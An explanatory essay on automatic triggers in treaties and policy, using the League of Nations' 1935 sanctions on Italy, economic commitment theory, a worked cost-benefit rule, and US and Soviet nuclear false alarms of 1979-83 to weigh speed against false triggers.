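# Automatic triggers in government and treaties: commitments to respond when a set condition is met

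## What an automatic trigger is

An automatic trigger is a commitment to respond in a stated way when a stated condition is met. Governments write such commitments into treaties, sanctions resolutions and budget laws. Members of an alliance may promise to help any member that is attacked. A parliament may order spending cuts for any year in which the deficit exceeds a limit. In AI policy, an "if-then commitment" binds a developer to add protections or stop work once a model shows a given capability. The main attraction is speed, because governments agree on the response before an emergency and don't have to reopen the argument when time is short and the offender may be an ally or an important trading partner.

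Some commitments described as automatic take effect without anyone having to act, while others only promise that a meeting will be held.

### The five parts

An automatic trigger has five parts, and if a drafter omits one, somebody else has to supply it later, usually under pressure. The *condition* is the event or measurement that sets off the response. If it is a measurement, the *threshold* is the value that counts as reaching the condition. The *evidence* is the information that shows whether the condition has occurred, and the *determiner* is the person or body with authority to declare that it has. The *response* is the action that follows. The fifth part is the way the response ends, which may be an expiry date, a vote, or an *override*, a power to stop or suspend the response after the condition has occurred.

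Suppose a law cuts every department's budget by 5% in any year when the deficit exceeds 3% of national income. The condition is a deficit above 3%, the evidence is the statistics office's estimate, and the response is the 5% cut, which ends when the deficit falls back below 3% or parliament votes to suspend it. The determiner, who decides whether the condition has been met, depends on how the law is written. If the cut follows directly from the published figure, the statistics office is in effect the determiner. If the finance minister must first certify the figure, the minister can query it, ask for a revision, or wait until after an election.

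### Four degrees of automaticity

Automatic triggers differ in how much human choice they leave between the condition and the response. The League of Nations, the association of states that tried to keep the peace between the two world wars, provides examples of these different degrees of choice.

1. The response takes effect by itself. Under Article 18 of the League's founding treaty, which the US State Department's Office of the Historian publishes with notes as *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*, a new treaty bound no member until the League had registered it.
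2. The response takes effect unless someone stops it. In October 1935 the president of the League's Assembly counted every silent government as agreeing that Italy had broken the Covenant, according to the minutes that Canada's Secretary of State for External Affairs printed in *Documents Relating to the Italo-Ethiopian Conflict* (1936).
3. An official must decide by a deadline. The League's Council had six months to report on a dispute that a member submitted to it.
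4. An official merely gains permission to act. Under a resolution of 1921, which a New Zealand newspaper reprinted in Papers Past's *Economic Sanctions*, a breach of the Covenant "merely entitles" other members to go to war with the offender.

A quick way to classify a commitment is to ask what happens if everyone with a role in it does nothing. The response still happens if it takes effect by itself or takes effect unless someone stops it. Under the "snapback" mechanism, for example, United Nations sanctions on Iran would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. No response follows if an official must decide by a deadline or is only permitted to act, though an official who misses the deadline has broken a duty.

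By this test, many commitments that politicians call automatic only require governments to decide whether to respond, or allow them to respond. NATO's Article 5 leaves each ally to decide what action is necessary. The League of Nations' guarantee, Article 16 of its Covenant, is a more instructive case because its wording was much stronger than the way it worked in practice.

### Article 16 on paper

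The condition in Article 16 was met only when a member went to war "in disregard of its covenants under Articles 12, 13 or 15". Those articles obliged members to take any serious dispute to arbitrators, to a court or to the Council, the League's smaller executive body, and to wait three months after the ruling or report before going to war. A member that completed this procedure could sometimes go to war without triggering Article 16.

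The response to a state that did not wait looked absolute. The state was *ipso facto*, by that very fact, "deemed to have committed an act of war against all other Members". The others undertook "immediately" to cut off all trade and finance with it, to prohibit all dealings between their nationals and its own, and even to prevent dealings between the offender and people in countries outside the League. The text was softer only on armed force, where the Council's duty was to recommend what each government should contribute.

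Taken alone, the economic clause describes an automatic response. But it did not specify who would determine that a breach had occurred, set rules of evidence or provide a way to end the sanctions. In October 1921 the Assembly, where every member had a vote, tried to address the first of these gaps by adopting amendments under which the Council would give an opinion on whether there had been a breach. The Office of the Historian records that the amendments never came into force because too few members ratified them, and that the resolutions the Assembly had passed as a stopgap still governed sanctions fourteen years later.

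Under those resolutions, every government had to "decide for itself" whether another state had broken the Covenant, but there was no deadline for deciding. A breach no longer created a state of war, and members were permitted but not required to take military action. The Council would recommend a starting date and, once a case arose, a joint plan, since members could not settle the details beforehand. It could also let particular states delay. Members could disagree about the facts, but formally, governments that found a breach could not then neglect their duties under Article 16 "without breach of their treaty obligations".

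### Italy, 1935–36

On 3 October 1935 Italian troops crossed the Mareb river from the colony of Eritrea into Ethiopia, a fellow member of the League, and Italian aircraft bombed the towns of Adowa and Adigrat. Ethiopia invoked Article 16 two days later. The Council gave a committee of six states until 7 October to say whether a state of war existed and whether Italy had resorted to war in disregard of the Covenant.

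The evidence was unusually good because most of it came from Italy. The committee quoted the Italian High Commissioner's proclamation that he had ordered the troops across the river, and Italian communiqués listing the places bombed and occupied. It held that a war need not be declared for Article 16 to apply. Fourteen Council members, including Ethiopia, accepted its conclusion that Italy had broken Article 12, and only Italy rejected it.

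The 1921 resolutions still required each government to make its own judgment. The Assembly's president told delegates that he needed "the assent of each Government individually" but declined to hold a vote. Anyone who disagreed could come to the platform, and he would take silence as assent. Austria, Hungary and Italy spoke against, and Italy's delegate, Baron Aloisi, also objected to counting silence as assent. Dozens of separate decisions, any of which might have taken months, went through in two days because only dissenters had to speak.

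Aloisi's argument from precedent was stronger. He said the Council's procedure had lasted seventeen months over the fighting between China and Japan and about two years over the war between Bolivia and Paraguay, and that nobody had talked of sanctions in either case. He meant this as a complaint of unfair treatment, but it is also fair evidence that the text of Article 16, which was the same throughout, did not by itself determine whether sanctions followed.

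This time they did, and a Co-ordination Committee of member governments adopted five proposals between 11 and 19 October. According to an official Irish account in Documents on Irish Foreign Policy's *The League of Nations, 1935-6*, governments agreed within three weeks of the outbreak, and each state then had to give effect to the measures in its own law. The main trade measures began on 18 November, more than six weeks after the invasion. Their text, in the Irish Statute Book's *Proposals Adopted by the Co-ordination Committee*, falls well short of Article 16.

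| What Article 16 called for | What members agreed against Italy |
|---|---|
| An end to all financial relations | A ban on loans, credit and share issues |
| An end to all imports | A ban on Italian goods, with exceptions for gold, silver and, later, books and newspapers |
| An end to all exports | A ban on arms, transport animals, rubber, tin, aluminium, iron ore, scrap iron and certain other metals; no ban on oil, coal, pig iron or steel |
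| An end to all dealings between nationals | No general ban |
| Prevention of dealings between the offender and non-members | Checks against re-export only |
| Armed force, if the Council recommended it | None |

The fifth proposal asked members to offset one another's trade losses. By the end of January 1936, fifty governments had reported that the arms embargo was in force, and forty-four had reported the same for the ban on imports from Italy. Austria, Hungary, Albania and Paraguay applied none of the measures.

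The omission of oil became the sanctions' best-known failing. In November the French delegate, Coulondre, gave the official reason, which was that League members did not control the whole supply of oil, steel or copper, so an embargo on them would fail. Spain's delegate, Cantos, found the resulting list absurd because it stopped Italy from buying iron ore but left it free to buy steel. Coulondre replied that steel cost more and that the ore ban's purpose was chiefly financial.

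On 6 November a smaller steering body, the Committee of Eighteen, approved a Canadian proposal to extend the embargo to oil, coal, iron and steel "as soon as the conditions necessary to render this extension effective have been realised". This second trigger was a poor one because it had no threshold or date, and the committee that had just put the matter off would decide when the conditions were met. The Belgian delegate warned that Italy would use the interval to stockpile. In December, after a fortnight of argument over an Anglo-French peace plan, the committee postponed the question to the new year, according to *Oil Embargo*, a press report in Papers Past.

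Experts finally reported in February 1936. Italy had used about 3.5 million tons of oil the previous year and had enough, including cargoes at sea, to last three to three and a half months. They concluded that an embargo by all the states on the Co-ordination Committee would work if the United States, which was outside the League, kept its exports to Italy at their pre-1935 level. Otherwise, it would only make oil harder to get and more expensive. In *The Consul at Geneva (Gilbert) to the Secretary of State*, the US consul reported hearing that, after Venezuela's representative objected, the experts removed a reference to the country's failure to apply two of the existing measures. An Oxford working paper, *1935 sanctions against Italy* (1997), also concludes that an oil embargo by the League alone would have failed.

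So the official reason was true, but it is doubtful that it was the whole reason. The committee had treated a higher price as reason enough to ban iron ore, but did not apply the same standard to oil, even though the experts expected an embargo by members alone to raise its price. Together We Learn's *Anglo-French Diplomacy, and the Initial Italo-Ethiopian Campaign of 1935-6* supplies a motive, reporting that the British and French foreign ministries did not want an oil sanction and worked on a compromise peace that would make one unnecessary.

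Article 16 did not say how the sanctions should end, so members had to improvise that too. By July 1936 Italy had won the war and occupied Ethiopia, so members dropped the sanctions. The Assembly's resolution passed by 44 votes to one, with only Ethiopia opposed, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, and the Co-ordination Committee set 15 July as the end date.

### What speed costs

A government that makes its response faster and more certain faces four kinds of drawback. The British Foreign Secretary, Austen Chamberlain, described three of them in November 1927, when critics pressed him to support a fixed definition of aggression.

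One is the *false trigger*, a response that goes off when the danger the rule was meant to address is absent. Chamberlain told the Commons that fixing the tests of aggression in advance would set "a trap for what was quite possibly the innocent party" (Hansard, 1927). The Italian case supports him. Aloisi called Ethiopia's general mobilisation the decisive act that had forced Italy to move. Ethiopia answered that it had pulled its troops thirty kilometres back from the frontier and had delayed publishing the mobilisation order until invasion looked inevitable. A rule that treated the first country to order general mobilisation as the aggressor could well have blamed the victim.

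The same precision makes a trigger easier to evade. Chamberlain predicted in a speech, reported in the Evening Star's *Disarmament* (1927), that an aggressor would carefully conform to whatever tests the League set and so escape the consequences. If Article 16 had required a declaration of war, Italy would have escaped this way, because it never issued one.

Chamberlain's remaining objection was to the loss of useful ambiguity. According to Papers Past, he said in the same speech that the Covenant's founders had left gaps on purpose, because a more rigid text would have put the League's existence at risk. Switzerland, for example, accepted the finding against Italy and joined some of the sanctions, but refused any measure it judged a danger to its neutrality. A stricter Article 16 might have produced fuller sanctions from fewer states, or kept Switzerland out of the League altogether.

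The fourth drawback is *mismatch*. A real danger takes a form the drafters did not expect, and the response is absent or wrong. Article 16 assumed a League whose members could cut off the offender's trade with the entire world, but in 1935 the United States had never joined and Germany was leaving. When the Co-ordination Committee met to end the sanctions, its chairman, Vasconcellos, said that they had halved Italian imports and cost Italy an estimated half of its gold reserve. He said they had still been incomplete because the League was not yet universal, as Papers Past's *End of Sanctions* reports.

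## Deciding whether to commit in advance

A trigger is worth adopting only if the time it saves or the trouble it prevents outweighs those drawbacks. In a collective response, somebody has to detect the event, and governments then have to agree on what happened, decide what to do, and carry out the decision. Each of these stages takes time, and a trigger mainly shortens the third, deciding what to do.

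### Where the time goes

Economists divide delays in interest-rate policy similarly. In lecture slides for the University of Oslo, Midthjell (2016) separates "inside lags", the time a central bank needs to recognise the state of the economy and put a policy in place, from "outside lags", the time the policy then takes to affect the economy. A trigger does not shorten outside lags. For example, Italy had at least three months' supply of oil in early 1936, so an embargo would have been slow to harm Italy however quickly the League imposed it.

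Carrying out a response can take up most of the inside lag. In 1935 the League took about four days to establish that Italy had broken the Covenant, twelve more to agree on sanctions and another thirty to bring the main trade measures into force. A list of sanctions agreed years earlier would have saved at most the twelve days. To save the thirty, members would also have needed to pass the national laws in advance.

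However, deciding is also the stage that can go on indefinitely. League members, for example, never decided to ban oil. A trigger is most useful in such cases, and an estimate of the days it saves will be too low if it leaves them out.

Committing in advance avoids arguments about how to respond, but some of that benefit is lost because governments argue instead about whether the condition has been met. Under the League's 1921 resolutions, a member could agree that Italy had broken the Covenant and still argue about whether to embargo oil. If the finding had triggered a fixed list of sanctions, a member that disliked the list would have had to dispute the finding. It might have claimed that no war had begun, or that Ethiopia's mobilisation had started it. Such a dispute can be worse than one over sanctions, because it gives governments a reason to deny facts they privately accept.

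### Why governments bind themselves

The classic argument for giving up a choice comes from bargaining theory, where a person can gain by making one of his own options worse. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a man who wants a house that is worth $20,000 to him, which the seller knows. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more in total than the house is worth to him. The seller can see this and so accepts $16,000.

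Deterrence can work in the same way. A state that would obviously fight if invaded doesn't need a treaty to say so, but a distant ally may prefer to stay out when the attack comes, and an attacker who expects this will not be deterred. Schelling suggested that defence treaties between strong and weak states are best seen as a way to surrender "an embarrassing freedom of choice". If the threat works, the ally never has to carry it out, so making the response more certain also makes it less likely to be needed.

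A commitment made in advance can deter the other side only if that side knows about it and believes it before acting. An aggressor who has already bound himself to attack cannot be deterred, and if both sides commit at the same time, they get the outcome each was trying to avoid.

Leaders can show resolve by tying their hands, which means making a public promise that would lose them support at home if they broke it, or by paying for something up front, such as mobilising troops. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, compared the two in a model and found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands. A leader who makes a promise loses support only by backing down, whereas a leader who mobilises pays every time. But tying hands also creates a greater risk of war, because a leader who would lose support by backing down is more likely to fight when challenged.

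Leaders in Fearon's model never bluff, but he noted as a puzzle that this logic does not seem to hold in every real case. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) offers part of an answer. Mobilising troops costs money whatever happens, but it also raises the chance of winning a war, so it ties leaders' hands too. Once a model includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible. The deterrence argument therefore holds only in a weaker form, since an adversary has some reason to doubt even an expensive commitment. These models do not show how often allies actually keep their promises, which is an empirical question.

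Governments may also need to limit their own later choices, even when their later judgment is sound. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave the example of a flood plain where society would be better off if nobody built houses. If the government only announces that it will never build levees there, people build anyway, because they know that the houses will be worth protecting once they are standing. The government then pays for the levees. A law against building on the plain would have avoided the expense.

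The general argument has two periods. In the first, people act on what they expect the government to do in the second. By the second period, their choices are fixed, so a government that picks the best policy from then on ignores how expectations of its policy affected those choices. The result is worse than the best plan unless that effect is zero or makes no difference to welfare. This problem can arise even if nobody is short-sighted. An aggressor can reason like the house-builder. Once it holds the territory, each of the other states may find that sanctions would cost more than they could still achieve, and an aggressor who foresees this has less reason to hold back.

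Kydland and Prescott's main example was inflation, and much of the later theory of commitment uses it too. In their model,

unemployment = u\* + λ(expected inflation − actual inflation),

where u\* is the natural rate of unemployment and λ is a positive constant. A government can push unemployment below u\* by creating more inflation than people expect. But people understand the temptation and come to expect the inflation, so unemployment stays at u\* and prices rise anyway. A government that could bind itself to stable prices would have the same unemployment without the inflation. In a more recent and more detailed model, Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues, in *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, find that the loss of welfare from being unable to commit is large compared with a regime of inflation targeting.

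Another advantage of committing in advance is that a government may not yet know whether its own exporters will bear the cost of a response, so it has less reason to hold out for an exemption. Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, builds this ignorance into a model in which a government picks an exchange-rate rule before it sees the first economic shock. He notes that in reality the government might already know something about the shock, which would "contaminate" its choice of rule, though less so the more weight it puts on the future. League members did not arrange how to offset one another's trade losses until October 1935, when each could already see what it stood to lose.

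This advantage is much weaker for a trigger aimed at a particular country, because everyone knows in advance which states are that country's neighbours and biggest customers, and those states will bargain accordingly.

### What they give up

The obvious drawback of committing in advance is lost flexibility. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, had about as strong a reputation for keeping inflation down as a central bank could have, but Debelle and Fischer point out that keeping it down still led to heavy losses of output in the early 1980s and in 1993–94. They find it puzzling that a bank with so much credibility presided over two big recessions, which should have been mild if people adjusted their wages and prices smoothly to a commitment they believed. The German record suggests that keeping a commitment can do serious economic harm even when people believe it.

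*Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* (McCallum 1995) argues that commitment and flexibility need not conflict. A central bank can keep average inflation low and still react to booms and slumps, because its average rate of inflation is separate from how it reacts. The equivalent for a sanctions treaty would be a schedule of different responses for different kinds of attack. Such a schedule would help with events the drafters can list, but not with any they leave out.

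Lists also take a lot of work to write. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) distinguishes laws by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, as when they set a speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour. With a standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, a court decides afterwards what the law required. A rule takes more work to write, because lawmakers have to investigate cases that have not yet come up, while a standard takes more work each time someone applies it. If a rule takes W more work to write and s less work on each use, it saves work overall only if ns is greater than W, where n is the number of uses.

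A speed limit passes this test easily because it governs millions of journeys. A rule for responding when a large state invades a small one might apply only once in a generation, and the invasion might look little like the ones the drafters studied. For events that are both rare and varied, it can take less work to agree on a standard ("members will respond to serious aggression") and work out its meaning when one occurs.

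Two things favor committing in advance. People are more likely to adjust their conduct to a rule they can read beforehand, so a trigger that never goes off may still have been useful. And in an emergency, s includes the harm done while governments argue, which may be so large that a single use justifies the drafting. Kaplow also separates when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is, since either a rule or a standard can be simple or complex. Drafters who want to avoid false triggers can therefore keep the trigger and add exceptions, but each exception raises W.

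### Commitments that can be overridden at a price

A government can choose a middle course between a rigid rule and no rule, as the economist Susanne Lohmann showed for central banks in 1992. In her model, a government hands monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. This keeps expected inflation low, but the banker does too little to protect jobs after an economic shock. So the government keeps the power to overrule the banker, but suffers a loss if it uses that power.

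When a shock is small, the government has too little to gain from overruling the central banker, who sets policy as he or she prefers. The government would overrule the banker in an extreme shock, so the banker gives way just far enough to prevent it. As Debelle and Fischer describe the result, policy responds proportionately more to large disturbances than to small ones. The government keeps most of the credibility of a strict rule in ordinary times and gets flexibility when shocks are extreme.

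The same reasoning applies to a trigger with an override. Suppose that suspending a set of sanctions would cost a government $3 billion in lost reputation and support. If the sanctions were mistaken, the government would let them continue if they would do $1 billion of damage, but suspend them if they would do $10 billion. A much smaller loss from suspending would lead governments to do it whenever sanctions were inconvenient, while a much larger one would make the override practically useless.

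Obstfeld found two difficulties with this arrangement when he studied fixed exchange rates that a government can abandon if it accepts a political penalty. First, the penalty has to fall on the policymaker personally and not on society. His example is a pay cut, with the money returned to the public budget. Second, even the right penalty can lead to quite different outcomes, depending on what people expect. If workers expect a devaluation, they ask for higher wages, unemployment rises, and the government has more reason to devalue. Some of these outcomes are far worse than a rate that nobody can change. Sanctions could have a similar problem. Exporters who expected sanctions to be suspended soon would hold on to their goods and staff instead of finding new customers, so their losses would grow and they would press harder for the suspension.

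### A decision rule

A government can weigh these considerations against each other with one inequality. It should commit if

q(1 − m)dc + D > fF + qmM

The symbols have the following meanings, and the right-hand column gives invented values for a worked example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance of a real event in any year, with the trigger in force | 0.05 |
| m | Chance that a real event is a mismatch | 0.3 |
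| d | Days saved by having the response ready | 30 |
| c | Harm done by each day of delay | $1 billion |
| D | Yearly value of the events that the trigger deters | 0 |
| f | False triggers per year | 0.1 |
| F | Cost of each false trigger | $5 billion |
| M | Cost of a mismatched response | $20 billion |

The left side is the trigger's average yearly gain. A real event of the expected kind has a yearly probability of 0.05 × 0.7, and the ready response then saves 30 days at $1 billion a day, so the average gain is $1.05 billion a year. On the right, false triggers cost 0.1 × $5 billion, or $0.5 billion, and mismatched responses cost 0.05 × 0.3 × $20 billion, or $0.3 billion. The trigger is worth having, with a net gain of $0.25 billion a year. If there are two false triggers a decade instead of one, their cost doubles to $1 billion a year and the net gain becomes a loss of $0.25 billion.

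Other small changes from the original values would also make the trigger not worthwhile. This happens if m rises above 0.4, if d falls below about 23 days, or if real events come less often than once in thirty years. If d were twelve days, the time a ready-made list might have saved in 1935, the trigger would lose $0.38 billion a year. Rarer events make the trigger less worthwhile because false triggers still cost the same, while fewer real events offset them. The inequality also leaves out the cost of drafting, which belongs on the right, spread over the years the rule is likely to last.

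Some inputs are easier to estimate than others. Past crises give a rough idea of d, and trade figures help with c and F. Drafters can estimate f by checking how often a proposed condition would have been met in past records when there was no danger. The chance of a real event, q, is harder to estimate, because something that happens once in twenty years leaves few cases to count. Estimating m is harder still, because it measures how often events will surprise the people making the estimate.

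Deterrence may be the hardest term to estimate, because an attack that never happened leaves no record, and D can easily outweigh everything else. Suppose that a real event does $100 billion of harm and that the trigger has lowered its yearly chance from 6% to the 5% in the table. D is then $1 billion a year, four times the net gain in the example, yet nobody could detect a change of one percentage point from a few decades of history. It makes sense to work out the sum with D at zero first. If the trigger isn't worthwhile on that basis, its supporters can say how large D would have to be to justify it and give reasons to believe D is that large.

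### Whether a sovereign can bind itself

One objection to committing in advance is that nobody can enforce the promise. A parliament can repeal its own law, and no court can make a state impose sanctions. McCallum argued that contracts penalising a central bank for inflation "merely relocate" the motive for breaking the commitment, because the government would have to enforce them and is subject to the same temptation. Schelling saw a similar weakness in his house-buyer's bet, because the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer.

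Such commitments can change what governments do, even though the objection is right that none is absolute. One reason is that a government can no longer avoid responding just by putting the matter off. It has to repeal a law or win a vote, and explain itself to its allies. The League's practice of counting silence as assent had this effect when it acted against Italy, although the invasion was so blatant that many governments might have agreed anyway, though perhaps not as quickly.

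Governments can also make it harder to back out. Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and procedures that make the rules slow to change. They suggested that Congress could pass rules for monetary and fiscal policy that take effect only after two years. A legislature could still change the rules, but the change would come too late to help with its current difficulty. They allowed an exception for emergencies, which is a problem for sanctions and defence pacts because those exist for emergencies.

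Sometimes the penalty for breaking a commitment comes from its later consequences. Halac and Yared, in *Inflation Targeting under Political Pressure*, model a central bank that has no outside enforcer and faces political pressure that the public cannot observe. The bank keeps inflation low because a breach would lead to a period of high inflation. For a member of an alliance, the corresponding penalty is that nobody believes its next promise. That loss is serious only if the government expects to need the alliance again.

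It is therefore more useful to treat reliability as a matter of degree, as *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Schaumburg and Tambalotti, 2003) does. The policymaker in its model makes the best possible plan, then gives in to the temptation to abandon it with a fixed probability that the public knows. Suppose that governments in the worked example above carry out the response only half the time, whatever the case. Every cost and benefit halves, and the net gain falls from $0.25 billion to $0.125 billion, but the trigger is still worth having.

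The answer changes if governments back out of some responses but not others. With two false triggers a decade, a government that canceled its response to half of them and carried out all its other responses would gain $0.25 billion instead of losing that amount. But governments may be most tempted to back out when the danger is real and the offender is powerful. If they backed out in half of the real events that the rule fitted, but still responded to false triggers and carried out mismatched responses, the original gain would become a loss of about $0.28 billion a year.

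## Setting the threshold: false triggers and missed events

In the worked example above, one extra false trigger per decade turned a yearly gain into a loss. The number of false triggers depends largely on where a rule's drafters set the threshold.

Suppose an alliance agrees to send help whenever a hostile neighbour masses a set number of troops near a member's border. The neighbour's exercises involve up to 80,000 troops, but it could invade with as few as 50,000. A threshold of 50,000 would trigger the response for every invasion, but also for large exercises. A threshold above 80,000 would prevent those false triggers, but the alliance would not respond to a smaller invasion. Because the troop numbers for exercises and invasions overlap, moving the threshold can reduce false triggers only by adding *missed events*, real dangers that do not set off the response. To reduce both, the alliance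 needs better evidence, such as whether the troops have brought field hospitals.

The United States faced this choice with its early-warning satellites, which look for the infrared glow of burning rocket motors but can also detect natural events that look similar. The satellites had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch without swamping the system with irrelevant detections. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) called this balance "a continuing problem". The military chose high sensitivity and relied on people to sort the results. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings or changes to the sensors, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. More senior commanders joined only four conferences in that time. Nobody had ever convened the highest-level conference,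 which would have included the president.

### How likely the danger has to be

After an alarm, a government has to weigh the harm of responding to nothing against the harm of ignoring a real danger. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, F the cost of a false response, and B the net benefit of a correct one, meaning the harm it prevents minus what it costs. Responding gains B with probability p and loses F with probability 1 − p, so it is worthwhile on average if

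pB > (1 − p)F, or p > F/(F + B).

In the worked example, a false trigger cost $5 billion and a correct response saved $30 billion. The government should therefore respond if the chance that the danger is real is above 5/35, or about 14%, as it would be even if five out of six alarms were false.

If a false response would do 99 times as much harm as a correct one would do good, the probability that the event is real must exceed 99%. Launching nuclear missiles on a warning may need even more certainty, since nobody can call them back. William Odom, a military aide in the White House, argued against such launches in a 1979 memorandum published by the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents. He wrote that the warning systems were "just not good enough" and that the missiles would hit empty Soviet silos. In other words, he thought the probability that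 a warning was real (p) was too low and the benefit of a correct response (B) was small.

Drafters need to set the threshold at the reading where the chance of a real danger first exceeds F/(F + B). The average chance across all alarms can mislead them, because a few very high readings that almost certainly indicate real danger can lift the average above F/(F + B) even when the chance is lower for many alarms just above the threshold.

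The formula also assumes the government must decide now. If better evidence will arrive soon, waiting may be better, provided the delay does less harm than the mistakes it prevents would.

### Why most alarms about a rare danger are false

If the danger is rare enough, most alarms are false, even with an accurate test. Suppose a test catches 95% of real events and goes off in 1% of harmless cases, and one case in 1,000 is real. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 are real, and the test catches 95 of them. It also goes off in 999 of the 99,900 harmless cases. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are real, which is too few to justify the response in the worked example.

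Now suppose the government responds only if a second, equally accurate test also goes off, and that the two tests err independently. Both go off in about 90 of the real cases and about ten of the harmless ones. When both go off, the event is therefore real about 90% of the time, but requiring both doubles the number of missed events from five to ten.

Much of this gain disappears if the tests share a fault. If one in ten of each test's false alarms comes from a fault that sets off both tests, there are about 108 false double alarms instead of ten, and a double alarm is right only 46% of the time. If half of the false alarms come from a shared fault, a double alarm is right only 15% of the time. Two intelligence reports that rely on the same informant can mislead a government in this way, as can two AI capability tests that use the same questions.

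### False attacks on American screens, 1979–80

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a mass Soviet missile raid. It also appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bomber force. The raid was a simulation; software for testing NORAD's computers had somehow passed into the live display. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes press reports that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake as a distortion. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after four months of investigation that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

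Officials had very little time to work out what was happening, because a president would have had only three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Five weeks earlier, a radar had mistaken a falling rocket body for a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom took the Pentagon's call at four in the morning and said afterwards that it made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

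Officers recognized the November alarm as false from information that did not come through NORAD's display. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the episode to President Carter in a memo included in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on the way, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon saw signs that the attack was not real. Brown wrote that officers conclusively judged the alarm false in under six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that NORAD took eight. Ten fighters took off during the alarm, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board.

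One alarm from this period nearly reached Carter. Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, wrote that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report that 250 missiles had been launched, then called again to say the number was 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom rang again with the news that the other warning systems were not showing any launches. The National Security Archive dates these calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) places them in June 1980.

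The June alarms came from a faulty chip. NORAD checked its lines to the other command centres by constantly sending them a message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. The chip randomly changed some of the zeros to 2s. Pavel Podvig, a researcher on nuclear forces, reconstructed the events of 3 June in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). Some of the times are approximate because the official accounts differ.

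| Time (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | SAC's screen shows two submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 2:27 | SAC orders bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected a launch |
| 2:29 | With SAC's screen clear, crews shut down the engines but stay on board |
| 2:31 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
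| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer starts a conference call |
| 2:49 | The duty officer moves to a higher-level conference, which brings in senior commanders |
| 2:51 | The Pacific airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally confirms that there is no attack |
| 2:58 | SAC ends its alert |

Air Force personnel told Hart and Goldwater that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. No sensor had detected a missile, and the numbers differed between centres and didn't follow any pattern a real attack would produce. Several screens had shown an attack, but they all depended on the same NORAD equipment, so they amounted to one source. The satellites and some of the radars also sent their data straight to the command posts, bypassing the faulty chip. The satellites and radars were reasonably independent of each other because a satellite detects a motor's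 heat and a radar detects an object in flight, so something that causes a false reading in one is less likely to cause one in the other.

The senators concluded that the United States was never close to starting a nuclear war. Podvig is less reassured, because officers kept following their procedures after they had good reason to believe the alarm was false. He finds no reasonable explanation for the higher-level conference at 2:49, which the senators described as a way to end the incident. NORAD later set up its computers as they had been on 3 June to try to reproduce the fault, which reappeared on 6 June. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again and took 17 minutes to end the alert.

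The senators are probably right about those two days, but the officers had an unusually easy case because the sensors were showing nothing. Three months earlier, the Soviet Union had launched four missiles from submarines in a training exercise, and one at first seemed as if it might be heading for the United States. A launch like that on the night of 3 June would have taken away the officers' best evidence that the alarm was false.

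NORAD then removed the missile counts from its line-checking message, and SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should check NORAD's data against data from the sensors before sending crews to their aircraft. NORAD also built a separate site for testing software to prevent another accident like the one in 1979, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, GAO. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before that accident but was refused for lack of funds. GAO later put the cost of fixing the 46-cent chip and the testing problems at more than $16 million (GAO testimony, 1985).

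### Five missiles, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then several more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the officer in charge at the satellite command centre south of Moscow. Soviet radars could give the country's leaders perhaps 15 minutes to respond to an attack, and the new satellites were meant to extend this to about 30.

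The five reported launches probably had a single cause. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) calculated in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the satellite, an American missile field in Montana and the sun were in line when the alarm sounded. High clouds over the field could have reflected sunlight toward the satellite, and the number of reports could have grown as different clouds caught the light. If so, the four later reports added almost no evidence of an attack to the first. The year after the alarm, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same fields from a very different angle, so that sunlight could not dazzle both at once.

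Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong, but the visual picture from the satellite did not confirm a launch. Petrov reported that the alarm was false. According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), he thought that a surprise attack was unlikely, that the United States would not begin one with so few missiles, and that the satellite system was too new to trust. An automatic rule based on the number of launches detected would have ignored his first two reasons, which concerned the base rate of attacks and what a real attack would look like.

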